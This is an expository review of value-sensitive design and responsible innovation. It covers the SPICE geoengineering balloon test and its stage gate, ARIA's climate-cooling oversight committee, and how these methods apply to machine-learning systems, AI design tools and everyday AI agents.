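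Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues have combined participatory value evaluation with VSD for autonomous military systems, which carry out some tasks without direct human control. This approach suits such systems because citizens rarely have any say in their design, and the values at stake, such as protecting soldiers and keeping humans in control, can conflict sharply. Participants can trade off these values only through the options that the researchers have written, so the researchers need to justify their choice of options and limits just as they would a choice of weights. A survey of the country that will own the systems also leaves out civilians who may live where its forces use them. VSD counts these civilians as indirect stakeholders, and a minimum standard for their protection should not depend on how the country's own citizens make the trade-off.

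## Applying anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness

In participatory value evaluation, members of the public choose among options that researchers have already written. Supporters of responsible innovation want to involve outsiders earlier, while people can still ask why those options are on the list and whether anyone needs the technology.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten based their 2013 framework on questions that the public tends to ask. They drew on a review of 17 British public dialogues about science and technology and sorted the recurring concerns into three groups. Product questions are about a technology's effects, process questions are about how people develop and control it, and purpose questions are about why they do so.

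Suppose scientists have engineered a potato to resist blight. Product questions include whether the new gene could spread to other potatoes and which farmers would benefit. Process questions include who designs the safety tests and who pays if something goes wrong. Purpose questions include why the researchers chose genetic engineering over conventional breeding and what the seed company stands to gain.

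Regulators mostly deal with products, and ethics committees deal with some parts of the process. Often nobody is responsible for questioning the purpose, because a funder has settled it before the researchers apply for money. The four dimensions are meant to bring questions about product, process and purpose into the work. The table gives a selection of the techniques and conditions that Stilgoe and colleagues listed for each dimension. They did not list signs of failure, so those in the last column are inferred from the conditions.

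| Dimension | Question | Techniques | Conditions for success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | What if this works, fails or spreads in ways nobody intended? | Scenarios, horizon scanning, technology assessment | Plausible futures, several points of view, researchers willing to speculate | Everyone discusses one future, usually the one in the grant proposal |
| Reflexivity | What are we assuming, and who would disagree? | Codes of conduct, moratoriums, training across disciplines | Scientists who accept a wider role, institutions that examine themselves | People check the quality of the work and nothing else |
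| Inclusion | Who else should help define the issue? | Citizens' panels, focus groups, lay members on expert bodies | A clear purpose, freedom to dispute the framing | Participants may discuss only how to introduce the technology |
| Responsiveness | What will we change as a result? | Stage gates, moratoriums, different patent rules | Leaders with the authority and time to change course | The plan stays the same and nobody explains why |

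### Anticipation without prediction

Anticipation means working through several things that could happen, so that people notice what would matter and prepare for it. It does not require predicting what will happen, just as a school can hold a fire drill without predicting a fire.

Predictions can end a discussion. If experts announce that a technology will arrive by 2035, the public may conclude that it can only adapt. In a scenario exercise, a team instead picks the factors it is least sure about, writes a few contrasting stories about how they might turn out, and asks what people would need to do now in each case.

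Macnaghten and the sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski used focus groups in a similar way to study solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. They asked people what kind of world the technology would bring about. According to the University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, the participants expected a higher risk of international conflict and serious threats to democratic government, and would accept the technology only under very specific conditions. These concerns could not have come from a climate model, which calculates temperature and rainfall. The focus groups identified political arrangements that people would want in place first, though they didn't show that conflict would occur.

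The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that this kind of exercise can waste moral attention, because people begin by saying "if this were possible" and soon discuss the consequences as though the technology were about to arrive. Stilgoe and colleagues partly answer the objection by requiring that scenarios be plausible, though this gives whoever judges plausibility a lot of influence. They also want anticipation to happen early enough to be useful but late enough that there is something definite to discuss.

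Scientists may resist the exercise because they see it as a threat to their autonomy or dislike speculating. But they already speculate when they describe the benefits of their work in grant applications. One useful check is that at least one scenario describes the technology working exactly as promised and still causing trouble.

### Reflexivity beyond quality control

Scientists constantly criticise one another's methods, but Stilgoe and colleagues wanted them to also examine the assumptions and value systems behind their projects, which they called second-order reflexivity, a term they borrowed. They also followed the sociologist Brian Wynne in holding that responsibility makes such reflexivity a public matter, as Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, notes in its review of the paper.

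In 1974, leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions that allowed most of the work to resume. The pause was an impressive act of restraint, but the organisers of the meeting kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. The participants thought hard about whether their experiments were safe, and much less about where the research was heading or who should decide.

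A code of conduct can encourage wider reflection by making researchers answerable for the social effects of their work. Some projects place social scientists in laboratories to prompt this reflection during daily work. Both techniques conflict with what Stilgoe and colleagues call the moral division of labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and others deal with the consequences. Individual researchers can't change this division alone. Funders and universities also have to examine their own commitments, for example to economic competitiveness.

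Reflexivity is the hardest dimension for outsiders to check because much of it happens in people's heads. The best evidence is a visible result, such as an assumption the team has publicly dropped or a conflict of interest it has disclosed. A paragraph about reflection in a grant application is much weaker evidence.

### Inclusion, and how to judge a public dialogue

One of the best-known techniques for inclusion is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s. A panel of about fifteen lay people reads about a topic, questions experts and writes its own report. Focus groups are quicker and better suited to exploring how people think. Lay members of an expert committee have continuing access to decisions, although the experts usually outnumber them.

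Stilgoe and colleagues took three criteria for judging dialogue from Michel Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe. Intensity covers how early the organisers involve the public and how carefully they choose who takes part. Openness covers how diverse the group is and whom its members represent. Quality covers how serious the discussion is and whether it continues over time. A single public meeting a month before a field trial would do badly on intensity and quality, even if hundreds of people came.

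A dialogue could meet all three criteria and still do little more than confirm its sponsor's view of the issue. Wynne argued that British institutions tended to treat public distrust as a problem for dialogue to fix, while keeping their own purposes and habits out of the discussion. The sponsor usually chooses the question, the background material and the experts. If the question is how to introduce a technology safely, for example, someone who doesn't want the technology has no obvious place to say so, and the final report may describe the objection as a concern about safety.

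Small choices of wording can also change people's answers. In an experiment with members of the British public, Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon (2015) found that people were more likely to support geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, if they had read a description comparing it to natural processes. An organiser can have this effect without intending to manipulate anyone, because comparing a new technology to a natural process such as a volcanic eruption is an ordinary way to explain it.

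Sponsors can reduce bias in how a public dialogue frames an issue by stating what the dialogue is for, letting participants rewrite the question, and giving critics a say in the background material. Some bias will remain, but without a dialogue the sponsor and its experts would frame the issue alone. The criticism is therefore a better reason to let others help frame the issue than to abandon public dialogue.

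### Responsiveness and the stage gate

Responsiveness shows whether the other three dimensions made any difference. A laboratory could write good scenarios, question its own motives and consult a well-chosen panel, and then carry on as planned. A responsive team may refuse what the public asks if it has good reasons, but it has to give those reasons. If the answer is always that nothing can change, outsiders can fairly conclude that the consultation was for show.

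Stage gates are scheduled points at which a project is reviewed and can be changed or stopped. Robert Cooper, a Canadian management scholar, popularised them as a way for companies to manage new products. At each gate, reviewers compare the project with criteria they set in advance, then let it continue, stop it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. Companies use mostly technical and commercial criteria. For responsible innovation, a funder adds criteria about wider effects and invites outsiders to help judge whether the project meets them.

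A gate works best when the reviewers have authority over the next payment. It should also come early, because stopping a project becomes more expensive with each stage it passes, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. The schedule needs some slack so the team has time for any extra work the reviewers request.

### SPICE: a hose, a balloon and five criteria

The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project was the framework's first serious trial. Sulphate particles from large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and SPICE studied whether people could produce the same effect. The project came out of a 2010 "sandpit", a workshop where researchers devise projects and mentors recommend which ones to fund. Most of its £1.6 million in funding came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder.

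Most of SPICE consisted of laboratory work and computer modelling. One part was a test at an air base in Norfolk, where a tethered helium balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose and the team would pump water through it. The balloon was a one-twentieth scale model of a possible delivery system, and the engineers wanted to see how it and the hose behaved in the wind. They planned to spray about 150 litres of water, or two bathtubs.

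The spray would not have affected the climate, but the test would have been Britain's first field trial of a technology that might one day do so. The funders therefore would release money for it only if the team passed a stage gate. Owen worked with the research councils to apply the framework to the project, and Macnaghten chaired the panel, which met in June 2011. Fondazione Bassetti lists the five criteria, and the University of Durham describes what else the panel wanted.

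| Criterion | Result in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| The team has identified and managed the risks, and they are acceptable | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team clearly communicates the project's nature and purpose | More work: a communications plan to inform public debate |
| The team has described possible applications and impacts, and arranged to review them | More work: a review of the risks and uncertainties of solar radiation management |
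| The team has ways to understand the views of the public and stakeholders | More work: wider engagement with stakeholders |

An ordinary safety review would cover the first two criteria, and the test was unlikely to fail them because it involved only two bathtubs of water. Under the other three, the team had to consider what the test might lead to. EPSRC had told the panel to look at both the operation and the "future applications and impacts" of the research.

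In September, before it had finished the extra work, the team announced in a press release that the test would go ahead within months. More than 50 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) then wrote to the climate minister, Chris Huhne, and to EPSRC, demanding that they cancel the test. The ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies and had earlier tried to stop nanotechnology, led the effort. The signatories objected that the test would break an international decision on geoengineering and weaken Britain's position in climate negotiations.

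EPSRC consulted Macnaghten and postponed the test. The ETC Group claimed that its letter had stopped the project. Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, disagreed. Brumfiel (2011) reported in *SPICE put on ice* that Watson attributed the decision to an advisory group's worry that the team had not talked to environmental groups before announcing the test. Both explanations are plausible, because the panel had asked for wider engagement in June and the letter showed what could happen without it.

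### The patent and the cancellation

A patent application then came to light for equipment to spread particles in the stratosphere from a balloon or airship, similar to what the project was testing. Cressey, in *Canceled*, names the applicants as Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the SPICE team, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the sandpit that recommended funding SPICE. They had filed it before anyone proposed the project.

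Davidson said EPSRC knew about the possible patent and he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. Watson said the team learned the details only a year into the project, which caused many members "significant discomfort". Tim Kruger, another mentor, had known that Davidson was looking into commercial opportunities but had not known about the patent application. The research councils ordered an external investigation. Cressey reported no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly.

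The panel had the team consider possible applications of the technology, but none of the five criteria required the team to say who would hold the rights to them. Ownership is one of the clearest questions about purpose, because it concerns who gains. In this case, a funder could have dealt with it by having the team disclose the rights on a form.

In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) shows that people close to the project understood the decision differently. Watson cited the lack of international rules, the patent, and the time needed to discuss both properly. Hunt said the team had "had enough of waiting" for the funder's permission. Peter Cox, the climate scientist who had directed the sandpit, pointed out that the project had never cleared the gate, which was reason enough to postpone the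 test.

Watson also explained that a further delay amounted to cancellation, because the test was supposed to inform the rest of the project and lost value as the grant ran down. With a fixed end date, the panel's request for more work was almost a refusal. The remaining research continued, and Hunt's group flew kites without any water to study how wind affects the string.

### How much credit the framework deserves

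The University of Durham wrote that applying the framework resulted in the withdrawal of the trial, and the University of Exeter, where Owen worked, also credits it with the team's decision. Durham made its claim in a submission to the national assessment of university research, which rewards evidence of influence outside academia. The submission quotes a more modest statement from EPSRC, that the stage gate and the responsible innovation approach had "encouraged" the team to explore issues connected to future uses of geoengineering.

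The gate made a difference. Without it, the team would probably have flown the balloon in the autumn of 2011, because the test was legal and physically harmless. The panel identified the lack of engagement before the campaigners' letter arrived, and the delay gave the team months to think. Watson's reasons also seem to come from reflexivity. Watson could "hardly imagine" a more harmless experiment, but the lack of international rules made even a scale model of the technology feel premature.

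But several causes acted together, so we can't know what would have happened in 2011 without the letter or the patent. The case also doesn't show that a gate can stop a team determined to continue, since the SPICE researchers cancelled the test themselves. Owen and Macnaghten, who had helped to design and run the process, also co-wrote the paper that presented it as a case study. They knew the process very well, but they had an interest in its success.

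Because EPSRC had already funded SPICE, the panel could judge the balloon test but not whether Britain should study this way of cooling the planet. Stilgoe and colleagues acknowledged that they had joined the project after it was funded. When Pidgeon and colleagues held workshops on SPICE, nearly all the participants were willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the technology. A funder that asked only about the trial could have reported overwhelming public support.

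John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, thought the team was right to cancel the test but regretted losing an interesting result, partly because he doubted that the technology would work. Hunt feared that some country would eventually try geoengineering without any agreement, and wanted sensible research done well in advance. Successful responsiveness can therefore mean losing knowledge, and a negative result from the balloon test might also have helped opponents of the technology.

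### Britain's outdoor tests since 2025

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has returned to the subject on a much larger scale. In spring 2025 it announced 22 research projects under its £56.8 million programme, Exploring Climate Cooling. Five include outdoor experiments, and ARIA expects up to three of these to take place in the UK.

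Several people from SPICE are involved. Stilgoe sits on the programme's Oversight Committee. Hunt leads a project to expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a sealed container, which a glider would bring back to Earth. According to *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026), Watson is developing drones to study volcanic eruptions. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* describes rules that directly address some of the difficulties SPICE had.

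| | SPICE | ARIA's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Start of outside scrutiny | After the funders had chosen the project | At the programme's launch, before ARIA chose the projects |
| Final decision on a test | EPSRC, advised by the panel | ARIA's chief executive, advised by the committee |
| Patents | An agreement not to profit from the results, but an earlier application that most of the team did not know about | A binding pledge to publish data and license patents free for research |
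| Physical limits | Specific to the balloon test | Effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, with no release of toxic materials |
| Public engagement | More engagement required after the first review | Engagement, and independent legal and environmental assessments, required before the committee's review |

The timing has improved the most. In *A Note on Joining the Oversight Committee for ARIA Program*, Shuchi Talati (2024) announced that she was joining the committee on the day the programme opened, about eight months before ARIA named the projects. Talati runs a non-profit that works for fair public deliberation on solar geoengineering. The committee can recommend approval, changes or refusal. ARIA publishes the committee's advice with the chief executive's reply, and has to explain any disagreement. Members may also criticise the decision in public.

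The patent pledge addresses much of the concern about private profit. Under its "pay it forward" clause, anyone who builds on the patents must offer their own patents on the same terms, which exclude commercial development. But part of the problem at SPICE was that interests were disclosed late, and a licence doesn't by itself reveal who has an interest when a funder is choosing projects.

### The first decision, in the Arctic

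So far, only one of the five projects has run an ARIA-funded outdoor experiment, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. In Nunavut, in northern Canada, researchers pump seawater onto sea ice in winter so that it freezes and thickens the ice. They want to know whether this slows melting in summer. The experiment started in January 2026 on about 0.1 square kilometres and could grow to up to one square kilometre if the communities support it.

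In a letter of 9 December signed by Stilgoe, the ARIA Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approving the plan. Its conditions were that ARIA confirm compliance with the law and Indigenous rights, and that the teams continue to engage with local communities. The teams had worked with local Inuit organisations, but the committee also wanted ARIA to seek consent from two bodies that represent Inuit more widely, the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami.

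The committee justified this by citing the researchers' aims. Real Ice, one of the participating organisations, says its mission is to "prove and scale" ways of preserving sea ice. Another, the Centre for Climate Repair at Cambridge, works on projects that could be ready for large-scale use within five to ten years. ARIA says that it funds neither deployment nor research to facilitate it. The committee accepted that these tests were small, but noted that they might be the first step towards something larger, with effects well beyond the two communities. "These activities have a meaning beyond the particular place and time," it wrote. The same was true of the SPICE balloon test, but its reviewers took this into account before it began.

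The committee suggested that ARIA could consider postponing if it did not have the wider bodies' consent by the start date. Nine days later, in *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding. Gur was satisfied that the two communities, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, had given free, prior and informed consent. He told the programme team to use its "very best efforts" to consult the wider bodies before the experiments, and to build consent with them over time. He also required an independent legal assessment, and told the researchers to explain to residents how to withdraw consent and how the teams would handle dissent.

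Gur therefore adopted most of the advice, but required an attempt to consult two large organisations where the advice had given a possible reason to wait. That may be defensible, because the people living nearest had agreed and missing the winter would have meant a year's delay. But it left only a few weeks, over Christmas and New Year, for the consultation. Postponing would have been a more serious option if the review had taken place earlier.

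The committee also described the limits of its work. It checks plans against the programme's principles, leaves legal compliance to others, and relies on what the research teams tell it. In this case it read the teams' documents and then talked to them. It has no investigators or veto, so its independence depends mainly on who its members are and their freedom to speak.

### Which questions remain closed

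The ETC Group, still a critic, points out in *ARIA* (2026) that Parliament exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act and that its funding decisions do not require peer review. ARIA voluntarily publishes a good deal, including engagement summaries, screening reports and research licences for the Arctic tests. But outsiders cannot use the act to demand what it chooses not to publish, which matters most when something has gone wrong.

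The group also says that the outdoor tests contravene the 2010 moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity that campaigners cited against SPICE. This blanket claim is less convincing, because the moratorium exempts small-scale studies in a controlled setting that are needed to gather specific data and have had a thorough environmental assessment. People can reasonably disagree about whether a patch of open sea ice is a controlled setting.

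A deeper objection is to the programme's purpose. *ARIA's 'Exploring Climate Cooling' Folly* (2025), by the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert and three colleagues, including Andy Stirling, called the programme "a new escalation in the push to normalize this dangerous set of technologies". On this view, careful governance of each experiment makes the whole programme look more acceptable, whatever the experiments find. Stirling had raised a related worry about responsible innovation in the 2018 paper with Audley Genus.

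Mark Symes, the programme's director, responds to such arguments by saying that ignorance is also dangerous, because governments or companies might use the technology in a crisis without good evidence or public scrutiny. ARIA also funds research on whether anyone should pursue climate cooling, and says the evidence could lead the world to reject it. This gives the question of purpose more attention than SPICE's panel could. But the committee's formal reviews concern outdoor experiments, and ARIA itself decided to spend £56.8 million on the subject.

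The international rules that Watson wanted in 2012 do not exist either. ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling or who would control it. In two ARIA-funded studies of how negotiations over these questions might go, politics and strategic competition tended to outweigh concern for the climate, and participants often overlooked scientific experts. A British committee can make British-funded experiments more careful, but it cannot set international rules.

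British communities have not yet tested the system. A team called BrightSpark has identified three possible UK sites where it would charge a patch of fog, about the size of a tennis court, to see whether the charge makes the fog reflect more light. It hopes to run the experiments in the winter of 2027/28. Another team would spray seawater, but not before 2028 and only with further funding. ARIA's public description compares the spray to natural sea spray, and the electric charge to what a person generates by walking across a nylon carpet. These comparisons help people judge the physical risk, which is tiny. They also resemble the framing that raised support in Corner and Pidgeon's experiment, so people at the local meetings should hear about the technology's possible uses too.

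It is unclear how much power residents will have. ARIA says that it puts an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient, but does not say how it will measure support. For Hunt's project, ARIA's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Materials (SAIM) Outline Engagement Plan* promises that communities can collectively "influence, pause or stop aspects of the project". But the plan's procedure for handling feedback gives researchers only three possible decisions on each concern: adapt the delivery, mitigate the problem, or explain why nothing can change. The team could add a fourth option, to stop, before it chooses a site, so that the procedure matches the promise.

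## Applying the methods to machine-learning systems

The SPICE panel could review the balloon test in advance because the team knew how much water it would spray, and where. Teams that build machine-learning systems usually know less about what their product will do, because programmers choose a general structure and a training procedure, and the computer works out the detailed behaviour from data.

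### What changes when software learns

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, use an imaginary tax department to explain the difficulty of applying value-sensitive design to machine learning. The department wants software to pick out returns for fraud inspectors. It trains a neural network to combine inputs such as the amount owed and past suspicions, adjusting the strengths of the network's connections during training. The values at stake include freedom from bias, which is among the thirteen on Friedman's list.

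With traditional software, a team might translate this value into a rule that the program must not use ethnicity, or stand-ins for it such as postcodes. That rule is not enough for a learning system, because its training examples may be unrepresentative, or it may copy the prejudices of the inspectors whose past decisions it learned from. Even if the team fixes both problems, the network may behave as though it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting the network. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent and opaque.

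This affects VSD's technical investigation in particular. The cookie team could count the menus between a user and a setting, but the tax department would learn little from looking at its network's connections. It would have to test the results, for example by comparing how often the network flags honest taxpayers from different ethnic groups. That comparison would require data on people's ethnicity, so checking for fairness could conflict with privacy.

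A system that keeps learning from inspectors' findings after release may also drift away from the version the team tested. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that this capacity to learn makes AI harder to control than traditional systems and more prone to unintended consequences. A company that trains a general-purpose model, such as a large language model that produces text in response to instructions, cannot list the stakeholders of every product that others will build with it.

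### When a system embodies a value

To check whether a system serves a value, a team needs to decide what counts as serving it. Van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed a criterion for ordinary objects in 2014, and van de Poel later extended it to AI. Under their criterion, an object embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and, because of that design, using it properly serves the value.

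On this account, a sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody wellbeing, because it fails to provide the wellbeing its makers intended. A bread knife can be used to kill but does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

Van de Poel distinguishes the values a system embodies from the values its designers intended and the values realised in use. A self-driving car may embody safety and still crash in exceptional circumstances. The distinction helps a team choose a remedy. If the design is sound but people use it badly, changing how they use it may be enough. If the design never served the value, the team has to change the design. If the harm comes from something nobody foresaw, the team may have to add a new value to its aims.

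A learning system can also lose a value, which van de Poel calls disembodying the value. The tax software might treat groups fairly at launch and stop doing so as it adapts, even if inspectors use it exactly as instructed. Designers can limit how far it adapts, or monitor it and redesign it when necessary.

The most debatable part of van de Poel's account is the requirement that designers intended the value. If a video recommendation system systematically spreads falsehoods, but its makers only wanted to please viewers, then on this account it does not embody untruth. Some philosophers would therefore drop the requirement, but van de Poel replies that a bread knife would then embody killing, and most objects would embody far too many values. He adds that once a harm occurs systematically, designers must design against it. This reply is reasonable, but it gives little help before a system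 is in use, when a company cannot yet observe a harm it has never considered.

For general-purpose models, the most useful part of the account is the use plan, a description of how people should use an object to achieve its purpose. Van de Poel holds that the same physical object can embody different values under different use plans. So nobody can say in general whether a language model embodies fairness. A school that uses it to suggest essay topics and a bank that uses it to screen loan applications have different use plans, and each use needs its own assessment.

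### Three changes to the method

Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to VSD for AI. The first is to add to the value hierarchy, as norms, seven principles that Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues developed for socially beneficial AI. Umbrello and van de Poel apply the first, fourth, sixth and seventh principles to the tax software. The other examples in the table are illustrations.

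| Principle | Meaning | Example for the tax software |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that tests could show to be unmet, and release in small steps | Try it in one district before using it nationally |
| Safeguards against manipulation of predictors | Avoid signals that people can easily fake | Do not rely on details that a fraudster can change at will |
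| Intervention suited to the receiver | Respect users' choices and circumstances | Let inspectors decide when to see its suggestions |
| Explanation suited to the receiver, and transparent purposes | Explain the system in terms its audience understands | Tell a taxpayer why an inspector is checking the return |
| Privacy protection and consent | Respect people's wishes about their data | Limit which records the department combines |
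| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant variables and stand-ins for them | Leave out ethnicity and postcode |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | Do not let automation displace people's own understanding | Let inspectors judge what the pattern in a return means |

The principles sometimes imply that a team should not use a particular machine-learning technique. If the department owes taxpayers an explanation that it cannot get from a neural network, it may have to choose a simpler method.

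The second change separates values to promote from values to respect. Umbrello and van de Poel take the values to promote from the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health. The values to respect come mainly from the European Union's expert group on AI, which lists human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The team should promote the first kind as much as possible and treat the second kind as limits on any acceptable design, like the minimum thresholds in the home-monitoring example. A company therefore could not justify treating patients unfairly by pointing to its contribution to public health. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that without this distinction, companies use worthy goals to legitimise systems that violate basic principles.

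The third change extends the work over a system's whole life, in four repeating phases. The team analyses the context, identifies values, formulates requirements, and builds and tests prototypes. It starts testing on a small scale, expands in stages and continues after release. If new problems appear, the team goes back to the earlier phases.

Umbrello and van de Poel use Corona-Datenspende as their illustration, an app that Germany's public health institute launched in April 2020. They treat it as a contact-tracing app, although it collected data such as heart rate and sleep from volunteers' smartwatches to map likely infections by postcode. They work from the prevention of harm, through the principles of privacy and fairness, to technical requirements. They also draw on experts' warnings about tracing apps, such as that employers might make a voluntary app compulsory, or that users might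 feel safe and keep less distance from others. Storing data on the phone addresses neither problem, which is a good reason to test how people behave as well as how the software performs.

The example analyses an app that was already finished, so it shows which questions the process raises but not whether a team following it would build a better product. Capasso and Umbrello (2022) propose a similar approach for voice assistants that nudge people towards healthier behaviour.

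### Value-sensitive algorithm design

Haiyi Zhu and colleagues had already developed a method for involving a community while a team builds an algorithm, which they called value-sensitive algorithm design (2018). They were concerned that machine learning relies heavily on past human judgements, which don't contain people's ideas about how things could be better. Their method has five steps:

1. Study the stakeholders' values, motivations and goals, and look for conflicts among them.
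2. Choose algorithmic approaches that suit these findings and build prototypes.
3. Work with stakeholders on how to introduce the algorithms, and collect their first reactions.
4. Put the algorithms into use, gather feedback and refine them.
5. Evaluate whether people accept the algorithms, how accurate they are, and how they affect the community.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on Wikipedia, where volunteer editors form groups called WikiProjects to look after articles on a subject. These groups need new members, so the team designed algorithms to recommend editors for them to recruit. A conventional approach would train a model to predict who joins and then measure its accuracy. Such a model could reproduce existing recruitment habits, including any tendency to overlook newcomers. The fifth step requires evaluating more than accuracy, because an accurate recommender could still annoy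 the organisers or draw editors away from work that Wikipedia needs.

Wikipedia suits the method well because its editors already discuss their rules in public and can ignore a recommendation they dislike. The taxpayers in Umbrello and van de Poel's example have no such forum and cannot opt out of an inspection.

In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked eight Korean Christians to keep diaries about their prayers for two weeks, and identified four values in the diaries: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then drew up four imaginary AI systems to assist prayer and discussed them with 21 Korean Christians. Many felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, especially when it played a large part in guiding them. A team that only asks which features people prefer might never hear this objection. Kwon and colleagues conclude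 that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice.

### How far researchers carry the process

Research on AI often stops after the first steps of value-sensitive design (VSD). *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2024) reviewed nine studies, selected from 819 articles found by searching a medical database for work from 2022 to January 2024. The review looked for elements of VSD even in studies that never named the method. Six of the nine mainly identified values, and only two covered prototyping. Most concentrated on values that matter to individuals and professionals, such as trust and autonomy, and gave little attention to equity, justice or employees' wellbeing.

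The search used one database and required words such as "value" and "design", so it probably missed relevant work in computing. The nine studies differ widely in what they did. In one, 17 patients, clinicians and designers discussed software that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that doctors can talk to them about their wishes for care. The discussion revealed five conflicts. The design team decided to examine other ways of fitting the software into hospital work and to make clear that the predictions were meant only to prompt these conversations. It also decided to shield the research from scrutiny on social media, which is harder to reconcile with transparency. In another study, 41 people, including some with dementia, helped shape a tracking app.

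*Designing value-sensitive AI* (2024) reviews design processes from industry and academia. It judges them on how comprehensive they are, how much guidance they give, and how sensitive their own methods are to values, in response to criticism that existing processes are weak in all three respects. The third criterion matters because a process that aims for fairness can still leave out the people whom unfairness would hurt.

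*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem. A model card is a document that describes an AI model's uses, performance and limits. The team based a new template on VSD's three investigations. For the empirical part, it studied 240 popular AI projects and how engineers worked with documentation, and produced a list of 217 fields. One person coded the projects. The research on documentation was useful, but the team did not study the people whom the models affect.

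The template also scores cards partly by how often existing projects include each field. Yang and colleagues complain that current documentation covers performance much more fully than risk, so giving more weight to common fields could preserve the imbalance they want to correct. This weighting also moves from "is" to "ought" again, because it uses what developers usually disclose to decide how much disclosure is enough.

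### Designers who use AI to design AI

Designers increasingly ask generative AI for product ideas. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) watched 18 designers do this. Each designer chose one value from a list of ten, spent 20 minutes sketching an AI product to support designers, using familiar tools such as ChatGPT, and then gave an interview.

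Most of the designers chose efficiency as their value. Sixteen had trouble turning their value into something concrete, and 13 accepted the AI's suggestions too early. One later realised that the suggestions had created a false sense of having explored the alternatives, because they looked plausible and matched the chosen value. The designers were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what success would look like.

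Several sketches conflicted with the values they were supposed to serve. A product meant to support autonomy checked designers' work against company standards, but the sketch showed no way to override it. Another, meant to support sustainability, would probably need constant data collection and retraining, and its designer did not address the environmental impact.

The researchers think participants chose efficiency so often partly because designers use AI tools every day. This is possible, but the participants chose their values before using AI in the session, and the task was to design a tool for work, which encourages a focus on efficiency. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many of these problems AI caused. The researchers also note that the exercise was not a full VSD process, because designers considered a single value and consulted no stakeholders.

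The same research group has built a set of cards to slow designers down, described in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen cards cover values that a design should enable and ten cover values it should safeguard, two categories based on Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction. Each card pairs a value with questions about possible harm.

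Thirty designers watched videos about the first version and rated its overall usefulness at 6.47 out of 7, but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Twenty-six were reluctant to leave the software they normally worked in. Twenty-one questioned the sliders for scoring a design on each value, and one asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" The team moved the cards into a popular design program, removed the sliders, and added a map on which designers place ideas between two conflicting values and discuss them. The ratings show that designers liked the idea, but not that the cards lead to better products, because the designers had only watched videos.

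### People who delegate work to an AI agent

An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, such as editing files or sending messages. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what people value when they hand over work to such agents. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, between January and April 2026. A language model selected first-person accounts and recorded the main value in each, whether the agent had met it, and which part of the system was involved. This left 73,093 posts.

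The coding scheme used twelve of Friedman's thirteen values and nine new ones, such as affordability and meaningful human control. The value at stake was met in 54.6% of posts, but this share varied widely.

| Group of values | Main concern | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Whether the agent serves the user's goals while working alone | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for its actions | 53.9% |
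| Affordable operation | What it costs to run | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it keeps working and users can repair it | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What it can access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who can use it at all | 42.8% |

People were usually positive about what the agent delivered. The value was met in 67.7% of posts about completing tasks, but in only 29.4% of posts about the work of supervising the agent and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. An evaluation that measures only finished tasks would miss most of these complaints.

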